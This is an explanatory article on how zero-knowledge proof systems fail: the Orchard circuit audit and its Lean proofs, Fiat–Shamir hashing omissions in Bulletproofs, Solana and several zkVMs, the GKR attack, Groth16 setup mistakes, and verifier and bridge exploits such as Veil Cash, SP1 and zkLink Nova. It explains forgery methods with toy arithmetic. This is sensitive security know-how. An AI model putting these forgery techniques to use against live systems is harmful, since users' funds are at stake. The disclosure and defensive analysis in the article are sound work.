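On 8 June, two consultants began a one-week audit of Orchard and Halo 2 for the Tachyon Foundation. zkSecurity (2026) reported finding nothing that affected the security of the deployed protocol, but cautioned that a week was too short to cover every component evenly. Some components in the same library were safe only because of how Orchard uses them. For example, the Sinsemilla hash function lets a dishonest prover alter the result for an empty message, but Orchard never hashes one.

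The consultants spent much of the week proving the soundness and completeness of the entire Orchard circuit in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical argument. They proved both, with one unproved assumption about the number of points on the elliptic curve. zkSecurity believes this work would very probably have exposed any remaining soundness flaw in the circuit as a whole.

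Its report also describes two weaknesses. The consultants had translated the circuit into Lean by hand, with help from AI, and no software checked that the translation matched the deployed code. Some specifications of the smaller components had also not been written or reviewed by a person. For example, the Sinsemilla flaw made the soundness theorem for that component false, so the AI-written translation required every message to have at least one piece. The proof then succeeded, but the version being verified no longer contained the flaw. This didn't affect the result for Orchard, which never uses empty messages, but the proof could mislead anyone reusing the component elsewhere.

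Before the flaw came to light, *Formally Verifying the Zcash Orchard Cryptographic Stack*, by a developer known as oxarbitrage, described Lean proofs covering much of Orchard's mathematics. One theorem established that double-and-add correctly multiplies a variable point, which is the operation the deployed circuit failed to enforce. The theorem is true, because double-and-add is correct when every step uses the right base point. But the deployed code let the prover choose the base point, and the theorem could not reveal that because it covered only the method.

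When Shielded Labs disclosed the flaw, it announced a project to formally verify the circuit. An earlier *Grant Application* on the Zcash forum had estimated that verifying Orchard's main components, along with some further research, would cost $201,600 over 18 months. By July, developers said AI had cut such work from years to weeks, according to The Block's *ZEC jumps 12% as Zcash nears mathematical proof against hidden counterfeit bugs* (2026). The Ironwood pool reuses the repaired Orchard circuit with minor changes, and The Block described it as formally verified when it opened. Zcash co-founder Sean Bowe said the effort had eliminated "all sources of undetectable counterfeiting bugs" from the new protocol.

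The June proof alone could not support such a broad claim, because it covered a translation that might have differed from the deployed circuit. zkSecurity was already working on a successor, in which software would check that the Lean version matched the deployed constraints and people would review the specifications at every level. Bowe's claim depends on that match and on the specifications being correct.

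### A requirement the circuit did not express

The Orchard circuit did not enforce part of its specification. The written protocol correctly required pk = [ivk] g, and the engineers could repair the circuit without changing that requirement. An attempt to prove that the deployed constraints implied this equation would have failed because an equality constraint was missing.

The flaw was hard to see even with a correct specification. Reviewers had four years to compare the protocol with the code. The code did constrain the base point, but only to stay the same throughout the loop, and a reader could easily have taken that constraint for the whole check. The earlier Lean proof missed the flaw because of a gap between model and reality. Its model described how an honest program multiplies, but the pool's security depended on what a dishonest program could get accepted.

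## When the security proof assumes an ideal that the running system lacks

Orchard's flaw was in a circuit, and the proof system underneath it worked as designed. Proof systems have flaws too, many involving randomness. Their security theorems assume that a verifier sends unpredictable challenges. A blockchain has no interactive verifier to send them, so the software computes them with a hash function.

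### From random questions to a hash

Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) compares a proof system to graded homework. A student seals the answers to 100 problems in locked boxes. The professor draws ten numbers from a hat and grades only those answers. A student who got half the problems wrong has about a 1 in 1,700 chance of passing. But if the student knew the ten numbers before sealing the boxes, solving those ten problems would be enough to pass.

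Cryptographers call the sealed answers a commitment, the random numbers a challenge, and what the prover then reveals a response. The Schnorr protocol, one of the simplest proof systems in use, has the same three steps. The prover wants to show that it knows a secret exponent x such that g^x equals a public number h. In a small example, g is 2 and the arithmetic is modulo 23. Exponents wrap around at 11, because 2^11 = 1. If x is 6, then h is 2^6 = 18.

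1. Commitment: the prover picks a random r, say 3, and sends u = g^r = 8.
2. Challenge: the verifier sends a random c, say 4.
3. Response: the prover sends s = r + c · x = 27, which wraps around to 5.

The verifier checks that g^s = u · h^c, and here both sides are 9. Real systems use far larger numbers, because with numbers this small anyone could find x by trial and error. A cheater who knew c in advance could choose s first and compute a u that satisfies the equation. The check works only because the prover has to send u before learning c.

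In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed computing the challenge as a hash of the public values, c = H(g, h, u). The prover can do this alone, and anyone can repeat the calculation later, so the proof becomes a file that requires no interaction. In protocols with many rounds, the software adds each new message to a running record, called the transcript, and hashes the transcript to get the next challenge.

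David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved in 1996 that this transformation is secure in the random oracle model. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) defines this as a model in which all parties have access to a public, uniformly random function. Nobody can predict the function's value for a new input without looking it up. Real hash functions are short, deterministic programs, so the theorem does not cover them. Cryptographers assume that a good one behaves enough like a random function.

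Even in the ideal model, a cheater gains something from the transformation. In a conversation the prover gets one challenge, but with a hash they can try one commitment after another until a convenient challenge comes up. If a false claim survives a random challenge with probability 2^−128, a cheater who computes 2^80 hashes succeeds with probability of at most about 2^−48. Cascudo, Hazay and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Security Analysis of Longfellow ZK*, give the full bound for a proof system from Google:

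> T · ε + (9/2) · T² / 2^κ

Here T measures the attacker's effort, ε is the chance of getting past any one round, and κ is the length of the hash in bits. Designers can make both terms negligible, provided the hash covers everything it should.

### What the hash must cover

Trail of Bits' *Coordinated disclosure of vulnerabilities affecting Girault, Bulletproofs, and PlonK* (2022) gives the rule of thumb that the hash must include all public values that are in the statement or that the prover computes during the proof. For the Schnorr protocol, these are h, u, and the numbers that define the arithmetic.

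If a programmer leaves out h, the challenge no longer depends on it, so a cheater can fix u, c and s first and then solve the equation for h. For u = 8, c = 4 and s = 9, h is 13. The cheater now has a valid proof of knowing the secret exponent of 13 without having used it. The omission has much the same effect as a missing constraint, because the prover can solve an equation that was meant to restrict them.

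The damage this does depends on the application. A forged proof about a random h is useless by itself, since anyone can pick an exponent and compute a matching h honestly. But Trail of Bits' *The Frozen Heart vulnerability in Girault's proof of knowledge* (2022) warns that the same flaw is probably severe inside a larger protocol, such as one where several parties sign jointly.

### Frozen Heart

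In April 2022, Trail of Bits disclosed a group of such omissions, which it named Frozen Heart. They affected seven code repositories, including two widely used libraries, SnarkJS from Iden3 and gnark from ConsenSys. In each repository, the hash left out public values it should have covered, so a malicious user could forge proofs of random statements, though Trail of Bits reported no attacks. By the time of the disclosure, four of the seven teams had published fixes and ING Bank had deleted its code. Trail of Bits could not reach the other two teams.

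Some of the programmers had followed the instructions in the paper that introduced Bulletproofs, a proof system for showing that a hidden number lies in a certain range. The paper recommended an insecure hash computation. MITRE's *CVE-2022-29566* (2022), an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, lists the paper itself as faulty.

The mistake stood in the Bulletproofs paper for more than four years, and code based on it was still running after the paper was corrected. Trail of Bits' *A mistake in the bulletproofs paper could have led to the theft* (2023) describes one case, the private payment network Incognito Chain. The network checks that the coins going into a payment equal the coins coming out, but the amounts are hidden and wrap around at a large prime. If that prime were 7, a payment could turn 1 coin into 3 coins and 5 coins, because 3 + 5 = 8, which wraps around to 1. Range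 proofs are supposed to exclude amounts large enough to make the total wrap around, so an attacker who could forge them could have created money.

Incognito's developers submitted a patch the day after they received the report. Trail of Bits believes the funds were safe, but says exploitation would have been hard to detect because the network hides the amounts.

The problem was widespread. Dao, Miller and colleagues (2023) surveyed open-source implementations and found 36 with incomplete hashes, affecting 12 different proof systems.

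### Two flaws in Solana's proof program

Solana, a large public blockchain, has an optional feature called confidential transfers, which encrypts the amounts people send. A built-in program named ZK ElGamal Proof checks that the encrypted amounts add up. In April 2025 a researcher reported that the program's hash left out some of the values in the proof. According to the Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem*, an attacker could have minted unlimited tokens or withdrawn tokens from any account that used the feature. Auditors had already reviewed the program. While distributing the patch, engineers found a similar problem elsewhere in the code that required a second patch.

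*Uncovering the Phantom Challenge Soundness Bug in Solana's ZK ElGamal Proof Program* explains another omission, which zkSecurity found in June. Some tokens charge a fee on each transfer, for example 1% up to a maximum of 2 tokens. The sender must prove that the encrypted fee is either the right percentage or the maximum, without revealing which. The protocol therefore lets the prover fake one of the two proofs by freely choosing that proof's challenge. The two challenges must add up to a number that comes from the hash, so the prover can't fake both.

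To save time, the verifier merged several equations into one. A program can check that A = 0 and B = 0 together by drawing a random w and checking that A + w · B = 0. Modulo 7, if A is 1 and B is 2, only w = 3 lets the false claim pass, and with a large prime the chance of a false claim passing is negligible. But this works only if A and B are fixed before the prover learns w. In Solana's program, w did not depend on the challenge the prover chose, so the prover could learn w and then adjust that challenge to make the merged equation hold.

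The omission was easy to miss because verifiers normally generate the challenges, and those don't need to be hashed again. The prover generated this one, even though it was also called a challenge. A one-line change fixed the bug, which could have let a forger avoid the fee, destroy tokens in a recipient's account or create new ones.

Nobody is known to have exploited either flaw. The lack of evidence means more here than it did for Zcash, because the recipient and a designated authority can decrypt transfer amounts and, according to zkSecurity, could have detected a forgery. The Solana Foundation's second *Post Mortem* (2025) also says that no real volume was moving through confidential transfers, so there was little to steal. Developers switched the feature off the day after the June report and disabled the whole proof program on 19 June. A new audit in August and September, Code4rena's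 *Solana Foundation* (2025), found no high- or medium-severity flaws.

### Six more systems

The security firm OtterSec found the same type of error in six newer systems. Its *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) calls them all zkVMs, although Expander and Binius64 are more general proof systems.

| System | What the hash left out | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jolt | Intermediate results that the prover claims | September 2025 | 3 October 2025 |
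| Nexus | Each component's claimed total in a consistency check | October 2025 | 24 October 2025 |
| Cairo-M | Public data, including the program's output | October 2025 | 31 October 2025 |
| Ceno | Claimed values that summarise reads, writes and lookups | November 2025 | 5 March 2026 |
| Expander | The public input | November 2025 | 21 January 2026 |
| Binius64 | The program's public inputs and outputs | December 2025 | 29 December 2025 |

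In all six, a prover could get a false result accepted. To demonstrate this, OtterSec challenged readers to prove to Jolt and Nexus that they knew positive whole numbers satisfying a³ + b³ = c³, which Fermat's Last Theorem rules out. OtterSec reports no exploitation of any of them. Each fix again took only one or two lines.

### Why programmers keep leaving values out

Academic papers usually analyse an interactive exchange between prover and verifier, then mention in passing that Fiat–Shamir can remove the interaction. In the interactive version, the prover has to commit to a value before the verifier sends the challenge. When a hash produces the challenge instead, that order is enforced only if the hash includes the right values, and papers often don't list them. The paper on PlonK, a popular proof system, told readers to hash the "transcript" but never explicitly defined the word. Trail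 of Bits found that several teams had misread it.

OtterSec adds two causes. Developers of each layer in a modern system may assume that another layer has hashed a value, much as Scroll's programmers each assumed somebody else was checking the bytes. Hashing also takes time, which tempts developers to leave values out of the hash when they seem harmless.

Solana's code used Merlin, a library designed to add messages to the transcript safely, as zkSecurity explains in an audit. But a library can't hash a value that the programmer never passes to it. Some designs avoid this problem by automatically adding to the transcript everything the prover sends. Binius64 was largely built this way, but its public inputs reached the verifier by a separate route, and nobody added them to the transcript.

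Ordinary tests don't expose the error because the honest prover and the verifier omit the same value and therefore compute the same challenge. Comparing the implementation with a correct one does expose it, even on honest proofs, because the omission changes the challenges. This simple remedy doesn't exist for missing constraints. Trail of Bits writes that published test data could nearly eliminate these flaws, but doubts that anyone will produce it for every proof system. Orrù's *Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (2026), a draft for an internet research group, sets out a generic procedure that could at least replace the instructions scattered across papers.

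### A program that predicts its own challenges

Including every value in the hash removes all these flaws, but a proof system can still accept false statements. Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed this in *How to Prove False Statements*, which they presented at the CRYPTO conference in 2025.

Cryptographers had known since the early 2000s that such failures were possible. In *On the (In)security of the Fiat-Shamir Paradigm*, Goldwasser and Kalai (2003) constructed protocols that are secure when the prover and verifier interact but insecure after the transformation, whichever hash function is used. But these protocols were designed to fail, and Ran Canetti, a cryptographer at Boston University, told Quanta Magazine that "nobody in their right mind" would design one that way.

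*Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Arnon and Yogev, 2025) illustrates the idea with a toy protocol. A prover claims to know a secret input that makes some program give a certain output. The prover commits to the input, the verifier sends a random challenge, and the prover reveals the program and the input. The verifier accepts if the program's output is either the claimed one or the challenge with a zero in front.

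The extra rule is odd but harmless in a conversation, because the prover has fixed both the program and its input before the challenge arrives, so the output could match the challenge only by luck. When the challenge comes from a hash function, a program can compute it. A cheater can therefore choose a program that outputs its own challenge. The verifier then accepts, although the program never gave the claimed output.

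The random oracle proof does not cover this possibility because, as Arnon and Yogev explain, it fixes the protocol and the program before introducing the random function, so the program has no access to that function. But a real hash function is a small piece of code that any sufficiently large program can contain.

Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Soukhanov applied this idea to GKR, a protocol that people use. GKR, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Guy Rothblum, checks a computation layer by layer at random points and has no odd extra rule. They constructed a program that computes which points the verifier will check and arranges its own internal values to pass at those points. They could also hide this program inside another one without changing what the other one does. In Quanta's example, a homework-grading program with the hidden part gives every student the same grade as before, but a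 cheater can use it to "prove" that wrong answers earned full marks. Neither testing the grades nor formally proving that the program grades correctly would reveal this flaw.

### How far the attack reaches

The attack works for every hash function, but each one needs its own malicious program, which the cheater must get the verifier to accept. In a mailing-list post, *Attacks on Fiat-Shamir transformation*, the cryptographer Kristian Gjøsteen suggests that systems may be safe as long as people choose their circuits independently of the hash function, though he says he is not entirely sure.

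Other experts disagree about the danger. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Schneier calls the affected situations "highly contrived" and expects no practical attacks. Justin Thaler of Georgetown University is more worried in the near term about ordinary bugs in Fiat–Shamir code. Canetti considers the attack serious, because programmers often modify complex code and an attacker could slip the malicious part in unnoticed. Yogev believes someone could easily use it to steal money.

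So far the evidence supports Thaler's priorities. Polyhedra sells Expander, a version of the system the researchers attacked, and patched it soon after they warned the company in January 2025. Ten months later OtterSec reported that Expander's hash had left out the public input, a much simpler flaw that an attacker could exploit without a malicious program. But Canetti's scenario is still plausible, since it only requires someone to accept a program because it gives the right results.

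Polyhedra's patch followed a suggestion from the researchers to make the hash function more complex than the program being proved, so that the program can't contain it. Arnon and Yogev call this "highly impractical" in general, because designers want simple, fast hash functions and large programs. They propose making the prover solve a hard computational puzzle before each challenge. The puzzle depends on the prover's commitment, and the challenge depends on the solution. The proof includes the solution, so the verifier only has to check it. A malicious program would have to solve the puzzle itself, because the prover must commit to the program's input before the puzzle exists.

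Arnon and Yogev proved their method secure in a different ideal model, in which the program may also consult the random function. Their proof covers protocols with three messages, while GKR has many more. They leave open whether the new model captures every real attack.

Google's Longfellow, which also builds on GKR, has three defences. It proves only one specialised kind of computation, its hash function is more complex than the circuit, and it adds work to the hash in the way Arnon and Yogev suggest. Cascudo and colleagues, who reviewed the system, judge these measures adequate. They know the subject well but are not entirely detached from it, because Yogev is one of them and the other three work with Ligero, a company that shares its name with a proof system Longfellow uses. Rothblum warns that stopping the current attack does not rule out another.

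### Wrong code and wrong models

In Solana's program and OtterSec's six systems, the code departed from the protocol. It omitted some of the values that the security theorem requires the hash to cover. A programmer with a complete list of those values could have found the omission by checking the code against it. In the early Bulletproofs implementations, the code matched the paper, but the paper's instructions did not match what the security theorem requires, so checking the code against the paper would not have revealed the error.

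The attack on GKR works even when the code follows the protocol exactly and the hash covers every value. The theorem about random oracles remains true, but it does not protect the system because it assumes that the program has no access to the hash function, and nothing in the deployed system ensures this. Verifying the code more thoroughly would not help. Designers have to either make the assumption true, as Polyhedra tried to do, or prove security in a model that does not need it. Anyone who relies on a world model to show that an AI system is safe faces the same choice.

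A paper can at least state what its proof does not cover. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) proves soundness for the interactive protocol with truly random challenges, and software checks the core of the proof. The paper explicitly excludes the Fiat–Shamir transformation, cites the 2025 attack, and does not prove that the challenges in the running system are uniform and independent.

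## Setup, verifier software and surrounding contracts

A system can accept false statements even with a correct circuit and a complete hash. Many proof systems need public parameters that somebody has to generate first. Ordinary software checks the proofs, and a blockchain program, called a contract, determines payouts. By late 2026, people had taken money by exploiting faults in all three.

### What a trusted setup produces

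Groth16, a proof system Jens Groth published in 2016, is popular because its proofs are very short. Before anyone can use it, somebody has to run a trusted setup, which draws secret random numbers and publishes elliptic-curve points computed from them. People can use these points to calculate with the secret numbers without learning them.

The small numbers from the Schnorr example show how. The arithmetic there was modulo 23, and powers of 2 wrapped around at 11. If the secret number t is 6, the setup publishes 2^t = 18 and 2^(t²) = 8. Anyone can then compute 2^(t² + 3t) as 8 · 18³, which is 12, without knowing t. (With numbers this small they could also find t by trial and error.)

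The prover turns the circuit and the witness into polynomials that are equal only if every constraint holds, and the verifier compares them at the single point t. Two different polynomials agree at only a few points. Modulo 11, for example, X² and X + 8 agree only at 6. A cheater who doesn't know t would have to be very lucky, but one who knows t is 6 can pick unequal polynomials that agree there. The setup draws t at random once and hides it, and t then serves as the challenge for every later proof. Anyone who keeps a copy of t can forge proofs for as long as the parameters are in use.

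Practitioners call these secret numbers toxic waste. Several people usually run the setup in turn, to avoid relying on one person to delete them. Each mixes in a random number and destroys it, and the result is secure if at least one of them is honest. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* describes a setup with two phases, in which the first produces parameters that any circuit can use and the second adds parameters specific to one circuit.

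Destroying the numbers helps only if the elliptic curve is strong enough that nobody can work them out from the published points. On 6 December 2026, researchers at the Ethereum Foundation warned that BN254, the curve behind Tornado Cash and many other systems, "should now be treated as insecure". White writes in *Assume it's cooked* that they did not explain the weakness or what an attack would cost. Nobody can change Tornado Cash's contracts, which held about $491 million, so the foundation could only advise users to withdraw. The foundation considers Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets safe (Abrams, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*).

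### The Zcash setup flaw of 2018

Zcash opened in October 2016 with an older proof system, BCTV14, which also needs a trusted setup. The paper that introduced BCTV14 gave a procedure for generating the parameters, and its output included values that honest provers never use. A cheater could use these values to bypass one of the verifier's checks, turn a proof of a true statement into an accepted proof of a false one, and so counterfeit coins. The values were in the public record of the setup ceremony because the participants had followed the published procedure, not because someone had failed to delete toxic waste.

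Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company that developed Zcash, found the flaw on 1 March 2018. By then it had been on the live network for 16 months and in the published paper for about four years. Another cryptographer, Bryan Parno, had examined the scheme in 2015 and found a different error. The company kept the discovery secret, took down the ceremony record, and replaced the proof system with Groth16 in an upgrade in October 2018. It disclosed the flaw in February 2019.

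The developers thought an attack unlikely. Rekt's *Default Settings*, an article on a site about cryptocurrency thefts, quotes them as saying it required sophistication "that very few people possess". According to zkSecurity, nobody knows whether anyone exploited the flaw. As with Bulletproofs, the mistake was in the paper itself. BCTV14 had no security proof of its own, and its designers had relied on its similarity to an earlier scheme.

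### A setup without its last step

In 2026, two projects had the opposite problem: a sound published procedure that nobody had finished. Groth16's verifier checks a single equation. In terms of the hidden numbers behind the curve points, it is

> a · b = α · β + γ · x + δ · c.

Here x summarises the public input, the prover supplies a, b and c, and the Greek letters come from the setup. Because γ and δ are independent random numbers, the prover can't use one of the last two terms to offset a change in the other. If γ and δ are equal, the two terms merge into γ · (x + c). The verifier then checks only the sum x + c, so the prover can choose c to compensate for a false input and doesn't need a witness.

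The program snarkjs, which many Circom developers use for the setup, first sets γ and δ to the same placeholder value. The second phase multiplies δ by a random number. If a developer skips this phase, snarkjs still exports a key, and honest proofs still pass.

Around 20 February 2026, someone used this flaw to take 2.9 ETH, worth roughly $5,000, from Veil Cash, a small private-payment service. A few days later, white-hat hackers, including a member of zkSecurity, emptied the contracts of a lottery called Foom to protect the funds before a thief could take them. zkSecurity values the tokens they removed at $1.4 million in one place and $1.5 million in another, while Rekt gives $2.26 million.

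According to Rekt, whoever took Veil's money later returned it, and a monitoring service rescued another 2.025 ETH from Veil's other pools, so Veil recovered everything. The two sums total 4.9 ETH, which may explain why zkSecurity's summary gives the loss as 5 ETH. zkSecurity describes the Foom case as a rescue, but Rekt is more sceptical and calls Foom's own account of an "elite white-hat response" sanitised.

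zkSecurity called these the first known exploits of live zero-knowledge circuits. That depends on what counts. In 2019, as Rekt recalls, Tornado Cash's developers used the missing constraint in their hash function to drain their own contract before anyone else could. If Foom's rescue was an exploit, so was theirs. In July 2025, someone also took about $5 million from the bridge of ZKSwap, a trading service. Blockaid's *How ZKSWap's $5M Exploit Could've Been Prevented with Onchain Monitoring* explains that the money left through an emergency exit, which should have validated a proof before paying. The failure there was in the contract, so zkSecurity could reasonably exclude it. Its main point holds either way: the faults at Veil and Foom were not subtle missing constraints.

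Pashov Audit Group had audited Veil, but its assignment did not include the verifier contract. zkSecurity admits that the same thing could have happened to one of its own clients, because auditors often don't get to see how a project is deployed. It now plans to insist on reviewing deployments. The check is easy, since the verifier's key is public and the auditor only has to compare two values in it. After the Foom incident, the security firm Dedaub searched many Ethereum-compatible blockchains for keys with this fault. It found no other affected verifier with significant recent activity or money.

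Groth16's security theorem assumes that γ and δ are independent random numbers, but in this deployment nobody had generated them that way.

### Values that the verifier did not check

A verifier also needs a reliable description of the circuit. In PlonK, numbers called selectors determine which constraint applies at each step, for example whether the circuit adds or multiplies. The verifier's key contains trusted commitments to the selectors. Dusk Network's verifier took four selector values from the proof and never compared them with the key, so the prover could choose them. OtterSec's *Unverified evaluations in Dusk's PLONK* reports that this let a prover bypass every constraint in the transaction circuit and mint any amount of the network's currency.

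Succinct's zkVM, SP1, had a less direct problem. It splits a long program run into pieces, called shards, and proves each one separately. Further circuits check these proofs and merge them, layer by layer, into one short proof. A flag indicates whether a merged proof covers the whole run. LambdaClass' *Responsible disclosure of an exploit in Succinct's SP1 zkVM* explains that the first of these layers accepted the flag without checking that the program had finished.

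This mattered because SP1 constrained a program's output only at the end of the run, so a run that stopped early left the output unconstrained. A dishonest prover could present an unfinished run as complete and claim any output. LambdaClass and its partners, 3MI Labs and Aligned, demonstrated this with accepted proofs that 42 is prime and that they held the secret key to the address that received Bitcoin's first reward.

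Later layers did check whether the program had finished, so a proof of an unfinished run would have failed if it had to pass through all of them. But Succinct's verification library also accepted proofs straight from the first layer, which was safe only if another layer always followed it.

In *SP1 Security Update*, Succinct's January 2025 statement, Guibas accepts that the missing completeness check was a serious flaw but denies that the open output was a vulnerability by itself. Succinct holds developers responsible for writing programs that don't halt early. That is partly right, because once the completeness check works, a prover can no longer make a program halt early. But a program that halts early by design would still leave its output open, and LambdaClass warns that a line of code that does this could look like a harmless way to save proving time. Succinct has since documented for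 developers the rule that programs must not halt early.

Blockworks' *Succinct's SP1 bug sparks transparency debate in ZK security* reports that Succinct fixed the bug before any money was at risk. The company had told customers through GitHub and Telegram, but critics wanted more openness. Succinct disclosed two other flaws at the same time, and two more followed in 2026.

| Disclosed | Affected versions | What the verifier failed to ensure |
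|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | before 4.0.0 | A proof marked complete covers a finished run |
| January 2025 | before 4.0.0 | The prover's list of components matches the verifier's key |
| January 2025 | before 4.0.0 | The hash covers the prover's claimed values before it produces a challenge |
| April 2026 | 6.0.0 to 6.0.2 | Two steps of the check use the same number of rows |
| October 2026 | 6.0.0 to 6.8.0 | The declared size of the data matches the data in the proof |

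The third flaw was a Fiat–Shamir omission, like those OtterSec found in six systems, in a library that SP1 relied on. Lev Soukhanov, who helped discover the attack on GKR, found it with Onur Kilic. Audits had covered the code behind the first two flaws. GitLab's *GHSA-c873-wfhp-wx5m* (2025) lists two audits for the component check and one for the completeness check.

The two flaws of 2026 are similar. GitHub's *GHSA-63X8-X938-VX33* (2026) describes the April flaw, which let a malicious prover build a merged proof from a shard proof that SP1's ordinary verifier would have rejected. The October flaw was in the ordinary verifier itself. A proof contains grids of numbers and states their dimensions, but the verifier never checked that a grid of 3 rows and 5 columns, for example, held 15 numbers. If the count was wrong, separate stages of the check could process inconsistent data and approve an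 invalid computation.

EconoTimes' *SP1 6.8.1 Closes a Rust Verifier Flaw That Could Pass Invalid Proofs* (2026) reports that version 6.8.1 compares the count with the stated dimensions. Succinct's advisory of 11 October rates the flaw as high severity and credits Vitalis Salis, who reported it for a bounty. Succinct had identified only one affected deployment, its own proving network, which accepted proofs from outsiders. Formal verification of SP1's processor circuits could not have caught the flaw, because it was in the software that checks the proofs.

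A shortcut in verifier software probably led to the largest known loss. The Liquid Network, a Bitcoin-based payment system, hides amounts and uses range proofs to stop people from creating money. Its software caches earlier results to avoid repeating work. Rekt reported in September 2026 that someone had exploited a collision between cache keys, the labels used to look up those results. When two items share a key, a program can use one item's result for the other. The attacker created about 4,000 unbacked coins and drained $320 million, then returned 3,400 bitcoin and kept nearly 600. People still disagree about whether the bitcoin kept was a bounty or stolen.

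### Contracts that release the money

Aztec Connect let people use Ethereum applications privately. Aztec Labs later retired the service and stopped maintaining it, but users' money stayed in the contract. Three years after the retirement, in 2026, an attacker took about $2.1 million from that contract. tech-for-dev's *Aztec Connect $2.2M Exploit* attributes the theft to a "trust boundary" flaw, meaning a fault where one part of a system relies on data from another. In its first statement, quoted in that article, Aztec Labs did not say which check had failed, but it said that it held no administrator keys and could not pause or upgrade the contract.

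zkLink Nova, a network that combines assets from several Ethereum-based blockchains, lost money in late October 2026. Networks of this kind process transactions in batches and summarise each batch in a single hash, its root. A bridge contract on Ethereum then pays out withdrawals that belong to a root it has accepted. According to Whale Alert's *zkLink Nova bridge exploit enables unauthorized withdrawals of about $779,000* (2026), Blockaid found that the attacker had used a forged root and withdrawn everything in one transaction.

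Fernandez (2026), in *zkLink Nova, una prueba forjada vacía su puente en Ethereum*, puts the loss at between $779,000 and $786,000 and concludes that the accounting of the network's state failed, not the cryptography. According to Fernandez, the bridge treated a root as the result of a proved batch when it was not. EconoTimes' *zkLink Reopens Five Nova Withdrawal Routes After Contract Attack* (2026) reports that by 27 November zkLink had reopened withdrawals to five blockchains but not to four others, including Ethereum.

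L2BEAT's *zkLink Nova*, a risk profile of the network, reports that a single ordinary account can upgrade the network's critical contracts, so users could lose everything without anyone having to forge a proof. Making contracts impossible to upgrade removes this risk but also prevents repairs, as happened with Aztec Connect and Tornado Cash.

Repairs can also spread slowly when many blockchains share the same software. ZK Nation's *Incident Report* describes an input missing from the circuit's witness in ZKsync, a family of such blockchains. Nobody lost money, but fixing the flaw changed the verifier's key, so every blockchain needed a new verifier contract. ZKsync upgraded its main ones, and the others followed on their own schedules.

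### Whether the simplest part was the weakest

zkSecurity thinks developers put so much care into the complicated parts of these systems that they overlook simple mistakes. Veil and Foom fit this explanation well. Their developers had skipped one command, and Veil's auditors had not been asked to look at the result. ZKSwap's emergency exit fits too, since such code hardly ever runs. Liquid's cache and Aztec's retired contract were also outside the core cryptography that researchers study most. They weren't necessarily simple, though, and it is easy to call a part neglected after someone has found a flaw in it.

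However, researchers also reported flaws, before any known theft, in parts that experts had already examined. Specialists had studied Zcash's first proof system and the Orchard circuit for years, and SP1's completeness code had passed an audit. LambdaClass blames the SP1 flaws on complexity and commercial pressure to release unfinished systems, and wants developers to simplify their code. If the warning about BN254 is right, even the elliptic curve, one of the most thoroughly studied parts, was weaker than people thought. The record therefore supports only the narrower claim that most of the known losses came from outside the circuit, often from parts that auditors had little reason or no permission to examine.

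Known losses are also a biased sample. A suddenly empty contract is sure to be noticed, as at Veil and zkLink Nova, but coins forged inside a private pool such as Orchard may not be. Sometimes a company can rule out an attack. EconoTimes' *Scroll Says 748 Finalizations During Vulnerability Period Used Regular Proofs* (2026) reports that Scroll, after repairing a verifier flaw in November 2026, said nobody had exploited it. According to Scroll, all 748 batch approvals made while the flaw existed had used regular proofs, and the special mode involved in the flaw had never opened.

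Such evidence is often unavailable for private systems. EconoTimes' *Aztec CEO Says Tierra Has Not Undergone Full Protocol Verification* (2026) reports that exploitation of a flaw in version 5 of Aztec's proving system remains unverified. The number of known exploits is therefore only a minimum, and it is least reliable for private payment systems.

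## What automated tools find and what they miss

Most known losses came from outside the circuit, but most published tools look for bugs inside it. According to Kolozyan and colleagues, these tools focus almost exclusively on Circom circuits. Circuits suit automation because software can check one important property without knowing what the circuit is for.

That property is determinism, which means that if (x, y) and (x, y′) both satisfy the constraints, then y = y′. A tool can disprove it by finding one input with two different outputs. The broken zero test modulo 7, for example, accepts both 0 and 1 as the output for the input 3. A tool that finds these two solutions has found the bug without being told that the circuit was supposed to test for zero.

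The tool assumes that each input should have only one output. This is usually right, but a circuit for "`out` is a square root of `in`" should accept both 3 and 4 for the input 2 modulo 7, because 3² = 9 and 4² = 16 both leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. Takahashi and colleagues point out that determinism checks give false alarms in such cases.

### One output, but the wrong one

The same team found a serious bug in a deterministic circuit from a project called zvm. The circuit updates two account balances after a payment by subtracting the amount from the sender's balance and adding it to the recipient's. Suppose the arithmetic is modulo 7, the sender has 2 coins, the recipient has 1, and the sender pays 5. The recipient's new balance is 6, and the sender's is 2 − 5 = −3, which is 4 modulo 7, so the sender has paid more than they had and now has more coins than before.

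The programmer had tried to prevent this with Circom's `assert` command, which stops the official program if the sender can't afford the payment. But `assert` adds no constraint, so a dishonest prover can delete the line. Subtraction and addition each have a single result, so the circuit is still deterministic and no determinism check would flag the bug.

Takahashi and colleagues look for such bugs by comparing the constraints with the program that computes the witness. They count a circuit as underconstrained if it accepts an input on which the program would stop with an error, or an output the program would not produce. In their benchmark, 55.2% of the root causes involved a program that stops with an error, and 44.8% involved nondeterminism.

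This comparison uses the program as a description of what the circuit should do, which is convenient because developers have to write the program anyway. It misses mistakes that appear in both the program and the constraints. For example, StealthDrop's program produced a valid signature as the nullifier and its circuit checked for one, so the two matched even though the design was faulty.

### How the tools search

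Static analysers read the code without running it and look for suspicious patterns, such as a value that the program assigns but no constraint mentions. They are fast, but what they flag is often harmless. For example, the correct zero test assigns `inv` without a constraint on that line.

Solver-based tools turn the question into formulas and pass them to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy the formulas or shows that none exist. *Automated Detection of Under-Constrained Circuits in Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Pailoor, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method behind one such tool, Picus. Veridise's *A16Z hosts Isil Dillig*, an account of a talk by one of Picus's designers, explains that real circuits have too many constraints for a solver to handle all at once. Picus therefore alternates between simple deductions and the solver. If the input is fixed, the equation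 a = 2 · `in` + 1 allows only one value for a, and b = a + `in` then allows only one for b, so neither step needs a solver. Picus uses the solver only for the harder values, then makes further deductions from each answer.

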